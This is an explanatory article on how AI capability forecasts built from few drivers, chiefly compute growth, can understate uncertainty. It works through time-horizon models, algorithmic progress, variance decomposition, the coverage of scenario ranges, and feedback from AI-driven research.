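# Scenario analysis in AI capability forecasting: when ranges built from few drivers understate uncertainty

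## Scenarios, drivers and ranges: the basic terms

In scenario analysis, an analyst describes several possible futures, each with its own stated assumptions, instead of making a single prediction. Climate scientists, energy agencies and governments have long used it, and it is now common in work on artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that civil servants can test their policies against. Forecasters of AI capability (what AI systems can do) often use simpler sets of scenarios that differ in only one or two inputs, usually the growth of computing power.

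Suppose that at the end of 2026 an analyst publishes three scenarios for AI in 2030. The computing power behind the largest AI systems grows 2.5 times a year in the slow scenario, 3.6 times in the middle one and 5 times in the fast one. All three assume the same improvement in methods: each year, developers need only a third of the computing power they needed the year before to build a system of equal ability. Multiplying the two rates over four years gives developers in 2030 the equivalent of about 3,200, 13,600 or 50,600 times the computing power of 2026. Because the scenarios vary only the growth in computing power, they don't show that the true figure will fall between 3,200 and 50,600. If computing power follows the middle path exactly but methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the multiple is about 218,000, more than four times the top of the range.

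The slow and fast rates come from measured trends. According to *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. The 3.6 is an illustrative value between them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar design to forecast when AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. The forecast is 2029 if OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and 2033 if it follows the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028.

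### Compute, algorithmic progress and time horizon

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers, often billions of them, to fit data.

*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It comes from better training data as well as better designs, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the name is probably a misnomer.

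*Effective compute* combines the two: it is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 3.6 × 3 = 10.8 times a year. A developer with 100 units of physical compute in the base year has 360 a year later, which do the work that 1,080 would have done with the old methods. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies three annual growth factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The report rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warns that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. Algorithmic progress is the least certain factor. Estimates of it vary widely, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put it at about six times a year.

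Effective compute is an input, while *time horizon* measures output as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, describes the group's procedure. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a capable newcomer two hours. The system itself may need only a fraction of that time, since the figure measures how hard the task is. Using METR's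 data, the Government Office for Science reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Whitfill and colleagues connect these terms in one equation, Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and F is the function that converts effective compute (AC) into time horizon. From two families of language models, they estimate that a 1% rise in training compute raises the time horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, if effective compute grew 10.8 times a year, the time horizon would grow about 2.9 times a year, doubling roughly every eight months. This is close to the seven months that METR's researchers found for 2019–2025. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate uses only two model families, and the fit flattens somewhat at the top.

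### Scenarios, ranges and intervals

A *scenario* is a description of a future that follows from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes one called "Progress Slows", in which AI systems in 2030 handle well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. The IPCC's *Glossary S*, from the United Nations panel on climate change, also requires the assumptions to be coherent and internally consistent.

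A *driver* is a quantity or condition that affects the forecast outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithmic techniques and data as key inputs to the most advanced AI, and each is a driver. Conditions that are harder to measure, such as how far countries cooperate, are also drivers.

An *omitted driver* is one that every scenario in a set holds at the same value or leaves out. In *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the energy demand of AI-generated video, the three scenarios for 2030 all use the same path for technical efficiency and leave out supply constraints, pricing and providers' strategy. Company strategy can matter a good deal, as when OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora.

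The *scenario range* is the distance between the lowest and highest outcome in a set. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) presents the International Energy Agency's scenarios for data-centre capacity up to 2030, which run from about 3% growth a year to about 21%, a range of 18 percentage points.

On a chart, a scenario range looks the same as a *prediction interval*, a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90% probability that the leading time horizon at the end of 2030 will be between one week and two years has stated a 90% prediction interval. Forecasters often obtain such intervals by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from probability distributions. The analyst in the opening example could draw growth rates for compute and efficiency, calculate the multiple for 2030,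 repeat this ten thousand times and report the range containing the middle 90% of the results. The interval would reflect both drivers, but it could be no better than the distributions the analyst chose.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges forecast for them. If a forecaster publishes twenty 90% intervals and fourteen contain the outcome, coverage is 70%.

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what happens if a stated assumption holds. Whitfill and colleagues assume in theirs that there will be no "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more compute. If that process began, the dates 2029 and 2033 would no longer apply, so they would not count as errors. The IPCC (2018) similarly separates climate projections from climate predictions because projections depend on social and technological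 assumptions that may never come true. Comparing a few conditional forecasts shows how the outcome responds to the driver that varies, but not how likely each condition is or what happens when another driver changes.

### Three ways a range can mislead

A range *understates uncertainty* when outcomes fall outside it more often than its stated or implied probability allows. A forecaster's 90% intervals should miss one outcome in ten. If they miss three in ten, they understate uncertainty, and if they miss only one in fifty, they overstate it.

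Too many misses may mean that the range is too narrow, or that it is wide enough but in the wrong place. Coverage alone does not show which. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. A correct 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. If the forecaster cuts this to 1.12, coverage drops to about 74%. Coverage also drops to about 74% if the forecaster keeps the right width but places the whole interval one standard deviation too low. The positions of the misses distinguish the two faults, because the narrow interval misses equally often above and below, while nearly all the misses of the displaced interval lie above it. Widening the displaced interval until it reaches 90% coverage again would make it almost 40% wider than necessary, whereas a better central estimate would restore coverage without widening it.

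The opening example can have either fault. If nobody knows how fast methods will improve, a set of scenarios that allows only one rate is too narrow. If the analyst assumes a rate of three and the true rate is six, every scenario is too low by a factor of sixteen. The corrected range would have the same ratio of top to bottom as the published one, but it would start at 50,600, where the published one ends.

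A range can also have the right width and position but describe the wrong quantity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasts of human-level AI tend to treat as one. First a developer has a system with the capability, then companies build it into products and working routines, and later it has a measurable effect on productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right. The gap between forecasts of different events can be much larger than the width of any single range. In a 2023 survey that the RAND report discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

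The width of a range can also depend on which quantity it measures. In the opening example, the highest scenario has sixteen times the effective compute of the lowest, but under the relation that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, its time horizon would be only about three and a half times as long. A reader who assumes that capability varies as much as compute will misjudge the range of capability, even if every compute figure is correct.

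### Sets that state no probability

Understated uncertainty is defined using a probability, but most scenario sets do not include one. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their four futures. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope, and the IPCC (2007) describes scenarios as alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". Planners disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities. Without a probability, there is no target coverage rate, but analysts can still check whether the outcome fell inside the set and whether users treated the set as bounds.

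Readers can check whether the outcome fell within a set of scenarios only if the scenarios specify a measurable quantity and a date. A set can also pass this check just because it is wide, and a narrow set that contains the outcome is more informative. Hobbs and colleagues describe four futures, ranging from a plateau at roughly the capabilities of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human beings, and it is hard to think of an outcome for 2030 that would fall outside them.

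Scenario sets with several drivers can also leave out some combinations of those drivers. For its first AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. An outcome could therefore lie between the extremes on every uncertainty and still be a combination that none of the final scenarios describes.

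What users wrote and planned for is the evidence of whether they treated a set of scenarios as bounds. *Powering the Future of AI* uses databases from the International Energy Agency, McKinsey and the market-data firm ICIS to build 21 pathways for data-centre capacity in Europe up to 2050. It describes its framework as capturing "nearly all plausible future market conditions". That phrase gives no number, but it implies a probability close to one and can be checked against outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues word their claim more cautiously, but they too call the span from plateau to superhuman systems a "plausible range". According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely".

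The two tests should be applied together. If the outcome falls outside a set of scenarios and users had not planned for anything outside it, the set misled them, even if it carried disclaimers. If they had used the scenarios only to look for weak points in a policy, the miss would matter much less.

### How many outcomes a verdict needs

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, so a single outcome can only give 0% or 100%. A forecaster whose 90% intervals are well calibrated misses 10% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only half of all outcomes misses 50% of the time. One miss is therefore some evidence of overconfidence, because it is five times as likely for the second forecaster, but it cannot show what either forecaster's coverage is. One success is weaker evidence of good calibration, because it is less than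 twice as likely for the first forecaster as for the second.

Even ten outcomes leave much room for luck. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than twice in ten, which would look like a respectable record. Fifty independent outcomes give a more reliable test. If ten or more misses count as failure, a forecaster with true 90% coverage fails about 2.5% of the time, and one with 70% coverage passes about 4% of the time.

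Independent forecasts are hard to get. If fifty forecasts for 2030 all rest on one path of compute growth and that path is wrong, they will tend to miss together and on the same side. They then provide little more evidence than a single outcome, and a range that was merely too narrow can look as if it was centered in the wrong place. AI forecasting already has few outcomes to check against, and Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

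A *hindcast* is a forecast for a date whose outcome is already known, made using only data from before that date. For example, an analyst might fit a trend to the time horizons of systems released before 2023, extend it to 2025 and compare the result with what METR measured. The analyst can check the forecast without waiting, but may unintentionally choose a model that fits the known outcome.

Some forecasts will be hard to score even when their date arrives. METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a month of full-time work is about 160 hours. To check whether AI systems reached a one-month horizon in 2029 or 2033, METR or someone else will have to build much longer tasks and find a way to measure how long people take to complete them.

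## Forecasts that vary only compute

OpenAI's computing power has grown roughly exponentially since 2018, and Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen to AI capability if that growth slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, compared with 2.5 times for the total power of newly sold AI chips. The leading developers can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, according to Epoch AI, their share may be so large that the growth of total chip production limits their own.

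Whitfill and colleagues built a model with one free input, the growth of compute. Everything else in the model either follows from compute growth or stays fixed.

### From compute growth to time horizon growth

The model starts from Y = F(AC), which ties the time horizon Y to training compute C and algorithms A. It follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of four times a year gives two times a year.

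Another equation describes where better algorithms come from. The authors take it from a standard economic model of research, published by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which a developer uses to try out ideas before training the final system. There is no term for researchers. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better.

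Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve slowly, the top of the fraction rises faster than the bottom, and progress speeds up. If they improve quickly, the bottom rises faster and progress slows down. Growth therefore settles where the two rise together:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

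With compute growing as fast as it does now, half of any departure from this steady state disappears within months, so the authors ignore the transition. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

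If γ(1 + λ/β) is a constant, c, then halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. The paper argues that c was constant from 2019 to 2025, because both growth rates were steady. Forecasting doesn't require knowing γ, λ or β, since c is past time horizon growth divided by past compute growth. For OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so c is close to 1. Separate estimates in the paper's appendix, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, give a roughly similar value of about 0.89.

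### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, F is a power law. Models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should then fall on a straight line in a plot of log time horizon against log compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods. They measured Llama's time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

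A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark had its own baseline (R² = 0.906). The flattening at the top may arise because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. A correction for this replaces each model's actual compute with the amount that an efficiently designed training run would have needed to reach the same prediction error. With this correction, R² rose to 0.949.

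The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, Llama and Qwen, and it isn't presented as decisive. It also tests only half of the model. Algorithms are the same within each family by design, so the fit can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Any model with a constant γ would pass the same test.

### Why the delay grows from four years to seven

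The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. It assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the computation a dollar buys keeps increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, one-month tasks are delayed by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80% reliability.

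The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one at any given time, so more of the growth it needs comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, a milestone due one year after that date arrives one year late, and a milestone due four years after it arrives four years late. If past trends continued, the choice of reliability would matter much less. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that moving from 50% to 80% would then shift the date by a few months on the recent trend, or by around a year on the slower long-run trend.

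### Where the other uncertainty went

The gap between 2029 and 2033 comes entirely from compute, because the model makes algorithmic progress follow compute. If algorithms instead kept improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate the authors estimate, while annual growth in training compute fell from a factor of four to a factor of two, time horizon growth would fall by about 26% instead of 50%. A doubling time of seven months would then lengthen to nine and a half months instead of fourteen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, predicts something closer to this, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons somewhat and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

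Algorithms could also depend on compute more heavily than the model allows. Epoch AI points out that some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, and that a few of these may account for much of the measured progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme illustration in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the level of algorithms and C is compute. Once A exceeds C, better algorithms don't raise capability until compute catches up. If developers stopped adding compute, capability would eventually stop rising, however much their algorithms improved.

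Whitfill and colleagues estimate the rate of algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 37. This uncertainty doesn't affect the forecast dates, because c already includes the true rate, whatever it was. Leaving the uncertainty out is legitimate as long as algorithmic progress follows compute. If it doesn't, the forecaster needs to know the rate.

The model also excludes feedback from AI systems that do AI research. It treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. Whether this is realistic depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits progress.

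Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 using raw compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, using the number of experiments that compute could run at close to the size of the largest models. The compute-only model is justified only if the elasticity is close to zero, and the same data support either estimate.

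An elasticity below 1 can still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a common formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about thirty times faster before compute stopped further acceleration.

Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues have since modelled the missing feedback. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%. At that rate, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of almost 0.6%, then to smaller ones, for a total of more than twice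 the original gain. So the feedback could be important without becoming a runaway process. However, the 9% rests on Anthropic engineers' own reports that AI made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high.

The feedback may also begin before the date the compute-only model forecasts. In its original paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, well short of a month. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, although *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half.

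Whitfill and colleagues say openly that the model holds only while compute is the bottleneck, and they call the OpenAI scenario "primarily illustrative".

They also test some of their assumptions, in one case by adding human researchers to the equation for algorithms and letting staff numbers keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This suggests that leaving out human labour makes little difference, but the test doesn't cover AI labour, which could grow much faster.

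Another check has a much larger effect. Because the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might be real, the paper fits a curve in which each additional unit of effective compute brings a smaller proportional gain. With this curve, the compute slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two years under the straight line. The curve therefore adds five years to the delay, more than the compute slowdown causes in the main forecast for the same milestone.

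### Halving compute growth and changing the constant

Suppose the leading time horizon is 10 hours, four doublings short of a 160-hour month. If it doubles every seven months, AI systems reach one-month tasks after 28 months. The table compares an error in c with a change in compute growth by giving the wait in months if compute growth halves, if c is 30% higher or lower, or if both change.

| | c 30% higher | c as estimated | c 30% lower |
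|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth unchanged | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Compute growth halved | 43 | 56 | 80 |

Halving compute growth adds 28 months, while lowering c by 30% adds 12. Compute looks like the more important driver partly because it changes by 50% and c by only 30%. The model multiplies the two, so halving c would have the same effect as halving compute growth. The errors also compound, so lowering c by 30% adds 24 months when compute growth has already been halved. The two compute scenarios alone give a range of 28 to 56 months. Allowing for the error in c roughly doubles the width of that range, to between 22 and 80 months.

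An error of 30% would not be surprising. According to Epoch AI, growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Unless growth in R&D compute also sped up by 40%, the ratio between the two growth rates changed.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

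Forecasters can avoid converting compute to capability by forecasting compute itself. Such forecasts are useful to regulators. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that 61 notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030 in a conservative scenario, 235 in a median one and 528 in an aggressive one.

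The scenarios differ in three inputs.

| Input, 2030 value | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Epoch AI makes the same assumptions in every scenario about hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and how compute is distributed across models. It gives each of these inputs a probability distribution rather than a single value, and draws an 80% interval around every scenario's count. Unlike the two dates from Whitfill and colleagues, these intervals show some of the uncertainty from inputs that the scenarios don't vary.

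Epoch AI built the scenarios around investment because it is easier to define and interpret, although the distribution of compute across models affected the count more when Epoch AI changed one input at a time. Physical limits helped set the top of the range. An early version of the aggressive scenario had a $2 trillion cluster, but training all the models in it would have required more electricity than seemed feasible, so Epoch AI halved the investment. Even the final version would need about 700 gigawatts for training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

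Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of the method on past data. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models above four thresholds in 2024 were off by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed, they were off by 8.5.

### Inputs and capabilities

Epoch AI's projection also omits algorithmic progress, but the omission matters less there than in a forecast of capability, where better algorithms change the outcome directly. The projection counts models above a compute threshold, so it includes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP whether its algorithms are good or bad. Better algorithms can change the count only indirectly, for example by making investment more attractive.

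A forecast that derives capability from compute needs a way to convert one into the other. Whitfill and colleagues use F, and the biological anchors model of 2020 used estimates of how much compute human-level AI would need. Such conversions can be unreliable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A count of models above that threshold would omit them, however capable they are.

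Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss (their error in predicting text) with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly raise capability without changing the pretraining loss.

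Capability is also harder to measure than compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that giving AI agents more compute during a test changes their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The compute series that Whitfill and colleagues use covers training and experiments but not the compute that models use when they run. One of the time horizon measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that many people overstate its precision.

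### What compute forecasts do well

Compute-only forecasts are still useful because they can show what happens if compute growth slows and the past relationship holds. A company or government considering a limit on compute needs to know this, even without knowing how likely a slowdown is. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web application where users can enter their own compute path and see the resulting time horizons.

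Some results are also more reliable than the dates. In the example of the 10-hour time horizon, halving compute growth causes a delay of about 22 to 40 months, depending on c. But if c stays constant and algorithmic progress follows compute, the slow path takes exactly twice as long as the fast one for any value of c. A planner can rely on that ratio without knowing whether one-month tasks would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2030.

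Compute is easier to measure than research talent or the quality of ideas, but developers keep much of the necessary data private. To convert OpenAI's spending into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used and how fully it used them. Estimates of how the compute was used differ even more. Whitfill and Wu assumed that developers use a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs took 10%.

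These forecasts are also relatively easy to check. By 2030, outside researchers should be able to estimate whether OpenAI's compute followed the slow path. If it did and the time horizon still doubled every seven months, the claim that the two grow in proportion would be wrong. If compute instead kept to its old trend, the outcome would test the 2029 date but not the 2033 date.

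## How leaving out a driver changes the width of a range

Suppose readers take a set of compute scenarios as a 90% prediction interval for the growth of effective compute, and every scenario holds algorithmic progress at the same rate. The interval is too narrow if four conditions hold:

- The future rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.
- That rate affects the outcome.
- Algorithmic progress doesn't offset compute, for instance by speeding up whenever compute slows down.
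- The forecaster hasn't stretched the compute bounds to make up for the omission.

The same argument applies to any omitted driver, but only if all four conditions hold, and each faces a serious objection in the case of AI. Some of these objections depend on quantities, such as how strong an offset would have to be, so the arithmetic comes first.

### The variance of a two-driver forecast

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance splits the variance of an outcome Y into two parts, given a driver X:

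Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part is the variance of the average outcome as X changes. The second is the variance that remains, on average, once X is known. If X is compute, and each scenario reports the average outcome for its level of compute, the spread between scenarios reflects only the first part. The second part is the uncertainty a forecaster would still have after learning the exact path of compute.

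Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency add up on a logarithmic scale. If the rates have standard deviations s1 (compute) and s2 (algorithms) and correlation r, the variance of the sum is

s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2

The correlation runs from −1, when one rate is always high where the other is low, to 1, when they rise and fall together. Scenarios that vary compute and fix algorithms at their central rate have a variance of only s1². They are wide enough if

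s1² ≥ s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2

Subtracting s1² from both sides and dividing by s2 leaves 0 ≥ s2 + 2·r·s1, or

r ≤ −s2/(2·s1)

A weak offset is therefore not enough, and no offset is enough if s2 is more than twice s1, because r cannot be lower than −1.

Scenarios can also let algorithmic progress respond to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model does. Let s1 and s2 be the standard deviations of the contributions from compute and algorithms, and r their correlation. If the response is linear, the variance between scenarios is (s1 + r·s2)², and the variance left out is s2²·(1 − r²). The omitted variance is zero only if compute completely determines algorithmic progress, as their model assumes.

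### A worked example

Suppose the 90% half-widths are 0.2 for compute and 0.3 for algorithms, in powers of ten a year. The true annual growth factor is then probably within a factor of 1.6 of the central estimate for compute, and within a factor of 2 for algorithms. With the central rates from the opening example, the 90% ranges for annual growth are 2.3 to 5.7 times for compute and 1.5 to 6 times for algorithmic efficiency.

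If both errors are normal, their half-widths combine as standard deviations do. If the drivers are also independent, the full half-width is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. The central growth rate of effective compute is 10.8 times a year, with a 90% interval from 4.7 to 25. The compute-only scenarios run from 6.8 to 17. Their bounds are 0.91 standard deviations from the centre (1.645 × 0.2/0.36), so they cover about 64% of outcomes rather than the 90% that readers assume.

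With perfect positive correlation, the half-widths add up to 0.5, and the compute-only range covers about 49%. It would cover at least 90% only if the correlation were −0.3/(2 × 0.2) = −0.75 or lower.

Forecasters can also make a range too wide by pairing high compute with fast algorithms and low compute with slow algorithms. Some population projections build their high and low variants this way. This pairing gives a half-width of 0.5 whatever the correlation between the drivers. If the drivers are independent, the range covers about 98% of outcomes. Each driver has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper bound, so the chance that both do is only 0.25%.

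| Correlation | True 90% half-width | Coverage of compute-only range | Coverage of high-with-high range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.20 | 90% | over 99% |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 79% | over 99% |
| 0 | 0.36 | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 55% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 49% | 90% |

### Errors that grow with the forecast horizon

If the growth rate is wrong by the same factor every year, the error compounds. After four years, the full half-width of 0.36 becomes 1.44 powers of ten, or a factor of about 28 in each direction. The compute-only half-width becomes 0.8, a factor of 6.3. Around the central multiple of 13,600 for 2030, the compute-only range runs from about 2,200 to 86,000, while the full interval runs from about 490 to 377,000. The compute-only range's coverage is still 64%, because both ranges have widened in the same proportion.

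If the errors are instead independent from year to year, good and bad years partly cancel out, so the half-width grows with the square root of time. After four years it is 0.72 rather than 1.44.

Uncertainty about the two drivers may also grow at different rates. Suppose that compute growth fluctuates around a known trend, while algorithms improve at a constant but unknown rate. After four years, the half-widths are 0.4 for compute and 1.2 for algorithms, and the compute-only range contains the outcome only about 40% of the time. The same set of scenarios can therefore be tolerable for next year but poor for 2030.

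### Feedback and thresholds

So far the drivers have only added up, but feedback makes the distribution lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues estimate feedback of about 0.6, meaning that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.6% gain, which leads to more in turn, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. If the feedback is 0.4 instead, the total is 1.7%, and if it is 0.8, the total is 5%. An error of 0.2 in the feedback therefore adds 2.5 percentage points in one direction and removes 0.8 in the other. If the feedback is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A range that is symmetric around the central forecast, even on a logarithmic scale, will be too short at the top.

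Measurements are consistent with a wide range of feedback strengths. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the recent acceleration at Anthropic was about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and METR attributes it mostly to AI.

A threshold can divide outcomes into two groups. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles AI's efficiency at the tasks it already does, and if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold research back. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings per doubling of research, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

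Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the model's six inputs. That share is 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Using the law of total variance, Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether progress keeps accelerating (its Sobol index). Learning the other five inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, since fast efficiency progress leads to continued acceleration only for some values of the other inputs. Scenarios that fix efficiency progress at a slow rate would therefore never show continued acceleration, however widely they varied the other inputs.

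The 49% depends on input distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so the figure is not a forecast.

### How uncertain is algorithmic progress?

A forecaster could defend a fixed rate by pointing to a stable history, but even a steady rate can be uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), long the standard reference, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The rate did not clearly fall after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. However, the study's 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of between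 1.8 and 6.3.

Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues base the figure of 6 times a year on a measure of capability that combines scores on many benchmarks. They first estimate how much capability rises with compute within a family of models that share the same methods, then attribute the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data for this. The first Llama family gives an estimate of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the statistical error in each, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less, but found no good reason to exclude it. When they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate is 9.

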